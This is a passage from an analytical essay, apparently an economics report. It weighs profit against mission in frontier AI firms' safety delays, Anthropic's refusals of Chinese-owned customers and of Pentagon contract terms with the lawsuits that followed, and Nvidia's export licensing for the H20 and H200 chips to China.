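In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two profit-seeking firms may slow down when a disaster would ruin both, but over a wide range of risks each will do so only if it expects the other to. Several facts fit this explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work after an incident that made a disaster look more likely. Amodei wanted every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face breach had happened to it. He and Altman agreed to admit evaluators, who could reassure each company that the other was not secretly racing. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus to mean that, apart from admitting evaluators, the company would limit its pace only if the whole industry did.

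Google's launches count against this explanation, at least if they mean that Google was racing. A profit-seeking firm in that middle range of risks should respond to a racing rival by racing, yet Anthropic kept its delay in place and announced more restrictions. But Anthropic was hardly pacing in the model's sense. Its overall progress was roughly twice as fast as before, and Mowshowitz describes recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan in its prospectus, so the November measures look more like precautions taken during a race.

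Even a firm that ignored its rivals would have reasons to take some of these precautions. The weights of a frontier model are among Anthropic's most valuable assets, so protecting them from theft is ordinary business prudence. So is waiting 14 days to inspect a model before letting it work on the next one. The prospectus warned that models which help build their successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported.

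Regulation and reputation explain why companies publicized the delays better than they explain why companies delayed. Democrats had just won a majority in the House, and their leader had promised in September to make AI regulation a priority, according to Johnson. As with the September accord, a company that expects a law gains by helping to write it. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that the leading labs could shut others out through rules that only companies with large legal teams can follow. Amodei's proposals weaken this complaint because they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. However, a company trying to reach the frontier would face the compliance costs just as it caught up.

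According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic was promoting a milder draft bill to Congress in October. The draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state rules. In his November essay, Amodei wanted regulators to have wider powers and states to be free to go further. Anthropic had said before the essay that it would change the draft's language on state rules, so it may have changed its position under criticism rather than telling two audiences different things.

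In the essay, Amodei opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm and wrote that complying with AI law should not protect them from lawsuits. This position is hard to explain by regulation alone, because a frontier company seeking only profit would normally want that protection. Still, stating it carries little risk when Congress has not yet written the bill. Lobbying by Anthropic against a liability shield that was close to passing would be stronger evidence of a non-economic motive.

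Amodei's own explanation combines mission and reputation. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, the practice attracts staff and customers, and competitors copy it to keep up. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic. If this works, the benefits of attracting staff and customers offset part of the cost of responsible practices.

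The strongest evidence that Anthropic's mission motivated the delay is that the company chose to postpone pretraining before Amodei publicly campaigned for delays, that no incident forced it to, and that in February it had dropped its formal pledge to pause. But it was also preparing a prospectus in which it would have to disclose such things, and protection against theft was a sufficient reason to wait. The alignment work could provide better evidence. If Anthropic's security were ready in January but it still postponed training because the model's alignment was not good enough, the risk of theft could no longer explain the delay. A profit-seeking firm might still wait to avoid selling an unreliable product, but that reason would be weaker if competitors were selling similar models without trouble.

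### Shared thresholds

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed shared thresholds. Eight days later Amodei asked for legal thresholds that would let the government block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. He preferred this to a limit on the computing power used for AI research because it rewards companies for developing better safeguards. Lifland favours the limit.

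Profit-seeking firms can benefit from a common safety threshold. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms can see where safe progress ends, so each can tell whether the other is pacing or racing. Real companies have to judge where that limit lies, and an optimistic one may sincerely believe it is being careful while training a model that its competitors consider reckless. Its competitors may then speed up. A threshold that everyone accepts would prevent this misunderstanding, so a firm's support for one is weak evidence that it has goals beyond profit.

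Agreeing on a threshold is difficult. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, probably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. In November, he did not put a number on any threshold. On the same day as his second essay, OpenAI published a statement signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it and asked every frontier company to promise the same, but they gave no numerical limit, timetable or means of enforcement.

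## Customers refused on political or ethical grounds

A firm that turns a customer away usually loses the money to a rival, whereas it can still sell a postponed model later. Anthropic turned customers away in September 2025, when it stopped serving companies controlled from China, and again in February 2026, when it refused the US military's terms.

### Chinese-owned companies

Anthropic barred customers in China and certain other regions, but Chinese companies kept buying its services through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a region Anthropic doesn't serve, wherever that organisation operates.

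Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force a subsidiary's Chinese owners to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their managers would prefer. A subsidiary in Singapore might therefore use Claude to build something that ended up with the Chinese military. Anthropic also gave a reason closer to its own interests, which was that Chinese firms could train their models on Claude's outputs and then compete with American companies.

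The short-run profit account predicts that Anthropic would have kept selling to these customers, since they paid and no law required it to drop them. According to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), an executive put the effect on revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", a little below the "several hundred million" that Amodei later claimed. Neither man said what period his figure covered. Anthropic's revenue was then just over $5 billion a year, so an annual loss of $200 million to $300 million would have been 4% to 6% of revenue.

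OpenAI had blocked access from mainland China in July 2024, so Semafor was too broad in calling Anthropic's ban the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China. A lawyer quoted by the Daily Tribune (2025) made the narrower claim that no major US AI company had previously imposed a formal, public ban "of this kind". In October 2025 Amodei still described Anthropic as the only frontier company that refused to sell to Chinese-controlled firms.

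If he was right, the Singapore subsidiary could switch to ChatGPT, and Anthropic lost the sale without keeping a strong model away from the Chinese parent. That would weaken the security and competitive arguments equally. Amodei later said that copying was generally not a major commercial threat, which weakens the competitive argument further.

A better profit-based explanation is that Anthropic excluded the firms to gain goodwill in Washington. Amodei noted that the Department of War had designated some of them as Chinese Military Companies, and a supplier to American intelligence agencies has an obvious reason not to sell to such companies. But if Anthropic wanted goodwill, it gained little. Within six weeks the White House's AI adviser was attacking the company in public, and within six months the Pentagon had blacklisted it.

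### The Pentagon's terms

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what followed, mostly from undisputed facts.

That autumn the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude, and the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions, those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

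Anthropic gave practical as well as moral reasons. Amodei told the department that Claude was not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, and that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI can do. He said the government can already buy Americans' movement and browsing records without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

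The restrictions were only written terms. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the military asked Claude to do. Dropping them would have required no engineering and added no delivery costs, so the short-run profit account clearly predicts that Anthropic would sign.

The department objected to Anthropic having control over military uses of its models. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said in a court declaration that Anthropic had expected officials to call for permission whenever they needed an exception. In a November 2026 television interview, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained more broadly that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. That doesn't match the two restrictions in the court's account. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*,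 put the department's case more carefully. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses leaves commanders unsure what they can rely on.

### The blacklisting and the lawsuits

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on the 27th to agree. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next afternoon, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

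The formal designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk followed in March and was narrower. It was based on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticising them in public. Her reasoning resembles a test for hidden motives, because she compared officials' stated fear of sabotage with their behaviour and thought that nobody who truly had that fear would act as they did. Days before calling Anthropic a danger, Hegseth had threatened to declare it essential to national security. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "I think we are very close here". The government also kept discussing work with Claude Mythos.

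In Washington, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 25 September 2026). The majority held that this law covers any supplier able to "manipulate" its software, with or without bad intentions. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority also found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public statements and the designation. The majority thought Hegseth had reacted to failed contract talks.

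Two courts with access to internal emails and sworn statements reached opposite conclusions about why the government acted. Outsiders who try to infer a company's motives from press releases have much less evidence.

If Lin is right, the government accepted a worse choice of suppliers to punish a critic, and that is a non-economic objective. But a large buyer can also gain from punishing one supplier, because the others will then accept its terms. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and he presumably wanted to discourage them from doing so.

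Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. No decision had been reported by early December, so the second designation still stands, and contractors may have to stop using Claude in work for the military.

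### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI signed within a day of Anthropic's refusal. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording and relied on other protections, including running the models on its own cloud systems and keeping security-cleared employees involved. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the agreed safety layer as "safety theater", though he later apologised for the memo's tone.

A few days after signing, OpenAI added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and Altman conceded that the rushed deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The amendment raises the possibility that Anthropic's refusal was less of a sacrifice than its reputation suggests. If the Pentagon would write a surveillance limit into OpenAI's contract, and if Michael thought a deal with Anthropic was close on 4 March, Amodei may have expected officials to give way, and a profit-seeking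 firm could also refuse an offer in the hope of a better one.

The bargaining explanation fits the months of negotiation better than it fits the end of February, when Hegseth had set a deadline and named the penalties for missing it. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier, which is hard to explain as a bargaining tactic.

### How much Anthropic stood to lose

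When Anthropic went to court in March, its executives estimated under oath the damage from the Pentagon's blacklisting. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* collects their estimates. The last column below compares each estimate with $18.8 billion, the amount Anthropic would have earned in a year at its first-quarter pace.

| Possible loss | Amount | Share of annual revenue |
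|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon agreement | at most $100 million a year | 0.5% |
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | over $150 million a year | 0.8% |
| Public-sector sales, if defence contractors cut ties | over $500 million a year | 2.7% |
| The whole business in 2026 | "multiple billions of dollars" | 16%, if $3 billion |

Amodei knew that Anthropic could lose more than the amount in the first row, because Hegseth had threatened on 24 February to cut the company off from the department's partners and from every other agency. If Amodei had put a 20% chance on losing $3 billion, the expected loss would have been $600 million on top of the agreement itself.

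Anthropic lost some business over the dispute. One partner replaced Claude in a project for the Food and Drug Administration, which cost Anthropic an expected $100 million in future sales. A financial technology company halved a $10 million contract and blamed the dispute. More than 100 business customers wrote to ask how the blacklisting would affect them.

Anthropic made these estimates while asking a judge for emergency help, when it needed to show serious harm. On 5 March, four days before it sued, Amodei had assured customers that the vast majority of them were unaffected. The estimates and the assurance can both be true, because the designation was narrow but frightened customers might read it broadly. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, relays Anthropic's claim that the exclusion has cost it billions in missed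 business, but no court has established that sum. Lin's order of 26 March lifted the broadest measures after a month, so the actual loss is probably closer to the middle rows of the table than to the last.

### Why growth hides the cost

Nobody can measure how much revenue the refusal cost Anthropic, because nobody can observe what the company would have earned otherwise. Its quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, but it might have grown more without the refusal.

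If a supermarket chain with stable sales offends some of its customers and then sells 5% less than the year before, the offence is a plausible cause. Such a loss is harder to detect at Anthropic, whose sales in the first half of 2026 were almost 14 times those of a year earlier, equivalent to growth of about 24% a month. At that pace, a company that permanently loses 5% of its revenue reaches any given level of sales only a week later than it otherwise would. A 25% loss delays it by about 40 days.

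No forecast is accurate enough to detect the loss of the Chinese-linked business. A careful analyst in mid-2025 might have expected sales to grow between eightfold and fourteenfold over the following year, to between $9.6 billion and $16.8 billion for the first half of 2026. The entire Chinese-linked business is smaller than the $7.2 billion gap between those figures.

A $3 billion loss was 16% of annual revenue at the first-quarter pace and under 5% at the third-quarter pace. The fair comparison is with revenue when Amodei decided, adjusted for the growth he expected. But sales to the refused customers might have grown too. If Chinese-owned companies had remained 4% of sales, they would have brought in about $650 million in the first half of 2026 alone.

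Refusing a customer costs a company less when it lacks the compute to serve everyone who wants its product, because it can sell the freed capacity to someone else. In early 2026 Anthropic was short enough of compute to commit more than $100 billion to buying it, so other customers probably replaced at least part of the business it turned away within weeks.

### Staff, customers, liability and political favour

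Anthropic competes for a few thousand researchers who can choose their employer, and many of them care about how the military uses AI. If losing a senior researcher costs the company $10 million, a refusal that kept ten from leaving would offset the loss of a year of the Pentagon agreement, even if all its revenue were profit. To offset a $3 billion loss, the refusal would have to keep 300 from leaving.

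Some evidence suggests that the refusal appealed to such people. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, in a personal capacity, while their employers competed for the same government work. But Anthropic was already ahead in the competition for staff before either refusal. In May 2025 SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way. It is impossible to tell from hiring since then whether people were drawn by the stance or by shares in a company about to go public.

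Consumers responded faster, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps on the weekend after the refusal. At $20 a month, about 420,000 extra subscribers would replace the most that the Pentagon agreement could have paid, a number that seems attainable after that much publicity. Replacing $3 billion would take 12.5 million subscribers. Amodei could hardly have counted on that many, and the known reactions among business customers were mostly fearful.

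Liability is a weaker explanation. American courts often protect contractors who build what the military ordered, and Congress gave telephone companies immunity in 2008 after they had helped with warrantless surveillance. But an autonomous weapon that killed the wrong people would be a disaster for its maker's reputation. A written ban that Anthropic couldn't enforce might still be useful to the company, because it could then blame the user for breaking the contract.

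Seeking political favour might explain the China rule, but not the Pentagon refusal, which lost Anthropic favour with many of the same officials. Anthropic kept some support in government. The National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos in April, and Amodei had what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks at the White House that month. But those agencies wanted a tool for finding software flaws, and would presumably have wanted it even if Anthropic had signed. This support did not stop the Commerce Department from shutting down Anthropic's best models in June.

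Of these explanations, the effects on staff and customers could together have made the refusal profitable if Amodei expected to lose little beyond the agreement. They are less plausible explanations if he expected the losses Hegseth had threatened. The refusal is therefore better evidence of a non-economic objective than the China rule, which put less revenue at stake than those threatened losses and was not made under threat of punishment.

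### The charge of regulatory capture

Before the Pentagon dispute began, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had already accused Anthropic of acting in its own commercial interest. In October 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published an essay arguing that people should be somewhat afraid of advanced AI. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that the company was frightening legislators into passing rules that would burden start-ups more than Anthropic.

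Clark called the attack perplexing and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects. A week later, Amodei noted that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He also cited the China rule as a case where Anthropic had given up revenue for national security.

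The exemption is a good answer to the claim about start-ups, at least for that law. It doesn't address the wider criticism that a reputation for caution sells software to banks and hospitals. Amodei can't easily deny this, because he has himself argued that responsible practices attract customers and staff. He and Sacks disagree mainly about whether Anthropic would keep those practices if they no longer helped the business.

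The Pentagon dispute came closer to testing Sacks's claim of regulatory capture than anything in 2025 had. A company trying to capture its regulators needs influence over them, and Anthropic gave up much of its influence to keep two clauses it couldn't enforce. Sacks could reply that Anthropic was aiming at state legislatures and a future Congress, where defying this administration may be an advantage. That is possible, but Anthropic would have been risking billions for a slow and uncertain gain.

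### Restrictions that firms dropped

Until January 2024 OpenAI's usage policies banned "military and warfare" applications. The company then removed that phrase but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. It said it wanted to allow national security work that fitted its mission, such as cybersecurity projects with the Pentagon's research agency. In June 2025 it won a contract worth up to $200 million from the office that hired Anthropic a month later.

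Profit was probably part of the reason for the policy change, but the contract came 17 months later, and the whole of it was worth 2% of OpenAI's annual revenue, then about $10 billion. By the standard that makes Anthropic's sacrifice of 0.5% of revenue weak evidence that it has principles, this gain is weak evidence that OpenAI lacks them. OpenAI's leaders may have wanted access to a much larger market later, or they may have come to believe, as Amodei says he does, that democracies need capable AI for their defence.

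Google's reversal is better evidence of how staff can constrain a firm. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It withdrew that promise in February 2025. Employees objected again, but the company didn't back down. If a firm adopts a stance to keep its staff, that stance should weaken when staff have less power to leave. By 2025 Google had been through two years of layoffs, although its best AI researchers could still work almost anywhere.

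Anthropic has moved in the same direction. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, by January 2026 its terms for the military permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, with fewer limits than ordinary customers faced, and it then offered to remove most of the remaining limits. The two it kept may be the ones its leaders value most. They may also have been the easiest to keep, since Amodei wrote that, to his knowledge, neither had yet interfered with the military's use of Claude.

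## Nvidia chips and China

Anthropic chose to turn customers away, whereas Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, spent years lobbying to keep its Chinese customers, who wanted to keep buying. The American and Chinese governments blocked most of the trade anyway, so this case tests market-based models against the objectives of governments rather than firms.

### From the H20 license to the November halt

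The US government has barred Nvidia from selling its leading AI processors to China since 2022. Nvidia responded with weaker chips that complied with the rules, including the H20, which it designed mainly for Chinese buyers. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 would need an export license. According to TipRanks (2025), officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and on 14 April they said the requirement would last indefinitely.

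Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the rule stopped it from shipping another $2.5 billion. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments.

The government reversed itself in July and began licensing H20 sales. In August, the Trump administration said that Nvidia and its rival AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if they gave the government 15% of the proceeds. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said later that month that no regulation yet required this. Nvidia earned only about $60 million under these licenses, so the government's share would have been about $9 million.

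In December 2025, after trade talks with China's president, Xi Jinping, Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a considerably more powerful chip. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office, put this into a rule in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions:

- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity sold to US customers for domestic use.
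- Exports could not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American buyers.
- An independent laboratory in the US had to test the chips.
- Chinese buyers had to follow compliance procedures, including screening.
- The chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, had to pass through the US and incur a 25% tariff there.

The US approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. But in May 2026 Kress said that Nvidia had earned nothing from the H200 licenses and didn't know whether China would let the chips in (MarketBeat, 2026). On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

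Sales to China finally rose in the quarter to 25 October, when Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200. On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping them. The company's forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 includes no data-centre compute revenue from China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). As of December 2026, the licensing policy seems to remain in force, but Nvidia isn't using it.

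### Beijing's restrictions

Chinese officials began discouraging purchases soon after the US government allowed them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security weaknesses in the H20, which Nvidia denied. Officials then urged companies to avoid the chip. That autumn, the press reported that customs officers were searching for Nvidia chips at major ports. In January 2026, as the US government was completing its H200 rule, Chinese customs officials reportedly told shipping agents that the H200 was not allowed into China.

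Beijing later made exceptions. In July 2026 officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, according to a report cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The total might be under 200,000 chips. Officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference, the work of running a trained model.

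ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200 deliveries in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each was thought to have a US license for up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. In practice this meant keeping them in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them, according to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware). By November several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 chips each, while about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong.

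The figure of 600,000 chips comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If Nvidia had sold all those chips for $2.4 billion, it would have charged an average of only $4,000 each. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a Chinese university agreed in October to pay 437,350 yuan (about $66,000) per H200 card. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded the sale of most of the stored chips, or other sellers had brought them to Hong Kong, or the estimate is too high.

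### Willing buyers and a large price gap

A market-based model predicts a sale whenever a buyer values a chip at more than the seller's cost of supplying it. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so a chip it sells for $30,000 costs it roughly $7,500. Chinese buyers were willing to pay far more than that. CNA reports that by the end of October sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier.

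If such a server still cost about $300,000 outside the mainland, it would be worth $600,000 more inside. The 600,000 chips would fill 75,000 servers, so the trade Beijing was holding up would have yielded a gain of up to $45 billion. The actual gain would be smaller, because so many chips would lower the mainland price. But even a tenth of it, $4.5 billion, would exceed Nvidia's licensed Chinese sales in the quarter to October.

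A worldwide shortage may explain some of the price rise. But according to TNW (2026), Nvidia had told customers to expect server prices to rise by a little over 15% from early 2027, far less than a tripling.

The H20 is a less clear test. On Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) in November, Kress blamed missing H20 orders on geopolitics and on an "increasingly competitive market in China", so some customers may have preferred Chinese chips. That explanation doesn't apply to the H200, which CNA says has capabilities that Chinese alternatives can't yet match.

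Chinese companies were also buying what they could. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards, at a combined list price above $35 billion. Firms on both sides behaved much as profit-seeking companies would be expected to, but the expected trade did not happen because governments could veto it.

### Forecasts and realised sales

The table compares what Nvidia said before each quarter about data-centre chip sales to China with the licensed sales that followed. The H20 chip needed no license until April 2025.

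| Quarter ending | Expectation | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2025 | no license requirement yet | $4.6 billion of H20s |
| 27 July 2025 | about $8 billion of H20 sales lost | no H20s |
| 26 October 2025 | zero in the guidance, but up to $5 billion possible | about $50 million of H20s |
| 25 January 2026 | zero | about $10 million of H20s |
| 26 April 2026 | unclear whether Beijing would admit the H200 | none |
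| 26 July 2026 | zero | no figure, but "very small" H200 exports by mid-July |
| 25 October 2026 | zero | $2.4 billion of Hopper chips |

(The $10 million is what remains of the $60 million earned under the H20 licenses after subtracting the October quarter.)

Nvidia's guidance of zero data-centre compute revenue from China was nearly accurate for a year, but the company was probably leaving China out rather than predicting no sales there. Leaving it out means Nvidia never has to explain a shortfall there caused by politics. Nvidia (2026) forecast revenue of $108 billion for the quarter to October, without any data-centre compute revenue from China. Actual revenue was $115.8 billion, and China accounted for almost a third of the amount above the forecast.

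Forecasts based on demand were much less accurate. In August 2025 Kress said H20 sales could reach $5 billion the following quarter if geopolitical obstacles eased, according to Fortune (2025). Actual sales were 1% of that. Nvidia has said China could bring in $50 billion a year, according to Fortune (2026). At that rate, its sales there would have totaled $75 billion in the six quarters after April 2025, but known licensed sales were about $2.5 billion. The comparison is a little unfair, since the $50 billion assumed that Washington would let Nvidia sell more competitive chips.

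Leading Chinese AI developers had been using Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US bars from China, in foreign data centres, according to UA.News' *Nvidia stops H200 chip sales in China*. BIS's November rule on remote access restricts this, and large data centres that want Nvidia chips must now certify that they don't serve Chinese customers. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, the largest of the analysts' forecasts.

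Jefferies' figure would be about five or six times Nvidia's chip sales to China even if those had stayed at $2.4 billion a quarter. It overstates Chinese demand, because a data centre with a few Chinese customers could lose access to Nvidia's chips altogether. But it suggests that much of the lost trade had moved abroad rather than disappeared.

Kress replied that the rule would not reduce Nvidia's total revenue, because other customers were already waiting for its newest chips. If she is right, Nvidia could lose the orders and still meet the revenue forecast.

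### Why Nvidia stopped

Kress didn't explain the November halt. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and the most vocal advocate of selling to China, had resigned as chief executive on 12 November over personal conduct. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that US investigators were examining whether an acquaintance of Huang's had helped smuggle chips to China. On the day Kress announced the halt, Nvidia also created a board committee on national security and export controls.

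A profit-seeking company could easily have made the same decision. Licensed sales to China were about 2% of Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter, and Beijing might have blocked future shipments anyway. The government investigating possible smuggling also decided where Nvidia could sell everything else. If continuing to ship brought in $2.4 billion a quarter but added a 5% chance of losing $50 billion of sales elsewhere, the expected loss would slightly exceed the gain.

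Washington issued its new rule the day before Kress spoke, so the rule, the change of leader or both could have prompted the halt. If the change of leader did, the timing could also mean that Huang had kept the Chinese business going out of personal conviction.

### The American trade-off

For the United States, a simple rule is to restrict a chip when

S > L + B

S is the security value of keeping the chip out of China. L is the profit American companies lose. B is the cost to the US of strengthening Chinese chipmakers, who gain customers because of the restriction and later compete with Nvidia elsewhere. If L is $5 billion a year and B is $3 billion, the restriction is worthwhile only if S is more than $8 billion.

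Huang's case rests mainly on B. He argued that export controls push Chinese customers towards domestic suppliers and permanently shut out American companies. Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips write software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and would have to rewrite much of it to switch. On this view, selling to China keeps its developers dependent on an American product, while a ban leads them to buy Huawei's chips and write software for those instead. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

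Supporters of the controls want to preserve the American lead by limiting the computing power of Chinese AI laboratories. The US also restricts exports of advanced memory and chipmaking equipment to China, and supporters have a good answer to Huang if Chinese factories are already making all the AI chips these restrictions allow. In that case, a ban on the H200 increases demand for Chinese chips but does not enable the factories to make more, and each H200 sold to China adds to the country's computing power instead of replacing a Chinese chip.

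The counterargument is that the restrictions could speed up China's switch to domestic chips by giving Chinese suppliers a captive market and stronger incentives, according to Shay Boloor, a strategist quoted by Sen in *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens*. Chinese production might barely change this year but be much higher in five years.

Beijing's refusal weakens Huang's argument, because Chinese chipmakers kept their protected market even after Washington permitted sales. Huang could reply that Beijing refused because the controls gave it a reason not to depend on Nvidia. Both points may be true, in which case lifting the controls now would not restore the dependence that Huang valued.

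L has also changed. The April 2025 rule cost Nvidia a lot because few buyers outside China wanted the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $650 million worth elsewhere in the next quarter. By November 2026 Nvidia had more orders for its newest chips than it could fill, so losing a Chinese customer cost it much less.

### Does a revenue share make the country safer?

Taking a share of the revenue for the US government doesn't make a chip less useful to the Chinese military. Suppose Nvidia sells a chip for $30,000 that costs $7,500 to make, and the sale does $25,000 of harm to American security. The United States gains $22,500 in profit and loses $25,000 in security, so it should block the sale. A 25% charge raises $7,500, but if Nvidia pays it out of its profit, the total US gain is still $22,500. If the Chinese buyer pays the charge on top of the price, the gain rises to $30,000 and the sale becomes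 worthwhile.

A charge can therefore justify a sale only if foreigners pay enough of it and the government is willing to accept less security in return for enough revenue. The charge might also make America safer by discouraging some purchases, but the buyers who value the chips least would drop out first, and a military laboratory or a leading AI developer would be among the last.

The volume cap, buyer checks and testing fit a security aim better than the tariff does. The cap limits how much computing power China can add, and the checks are meant to keep chips from the most worrying users. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government routed the chips through the US and charged an import tariff.

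Security concerns alone do not easily explain the changes in policy either. In April 2025, officials restricted the H20 indefinitely because they thought it might end up in a supercomputer. An outside group quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* agreed, arguing that Tencent and DeepSeek had probably already broken existing rules on chips in supercomputers. Three months later, the government was licensing the same chip. Improvements in Chinese chips could have made the H20 seem less risky, but officials then approved the far more powerful H200 after months of lobbying by Huang and a round of trade talks.

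Kessler defended the H200 decision partly on industrial grounds, saying controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, he later pressed his staff to approve sales faster. The report relies on three unnamed sources, and he may have been impatient with a slow office rather than seeking revenue. But the whole record looks more like a government trading some security for exports, tariff income and better relations with Beijing than one following a fixed security rule.

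### Refusal as insurance

China's decision involves a different trade-off. Letting companies buy Nvidia's chips gives them better performance now, but Washington may cut off the supply later. Refusing the chips pays if

p × C > D

D is what China loses in a year by using worse chips. p is the chance of chip imports being cut off that year. C is the extra damage a cut-off would do if China had relied on imports instead of building up its own chipmakers.

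Let D be $10 billion, roughly the $45 billion estimated above spread over four or five years of use. Let C be $60 billion, an invented figure. Refusing is worthwhile if p is above about 17%. In 2022, 2023 and 2025, the US government cut off chips that Nvidia had been able to sell to China, so a Chinese planner could reasonably put p at 25%. At that probability, refusing would avoid $15 billion of expected damage at a cost of $10 billion.

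The same reasoning can explain the exceptions. Suppose that Nvidia's advantage is greater in training, while inference provides most of the demand that Chinese chipmakers need to grow:

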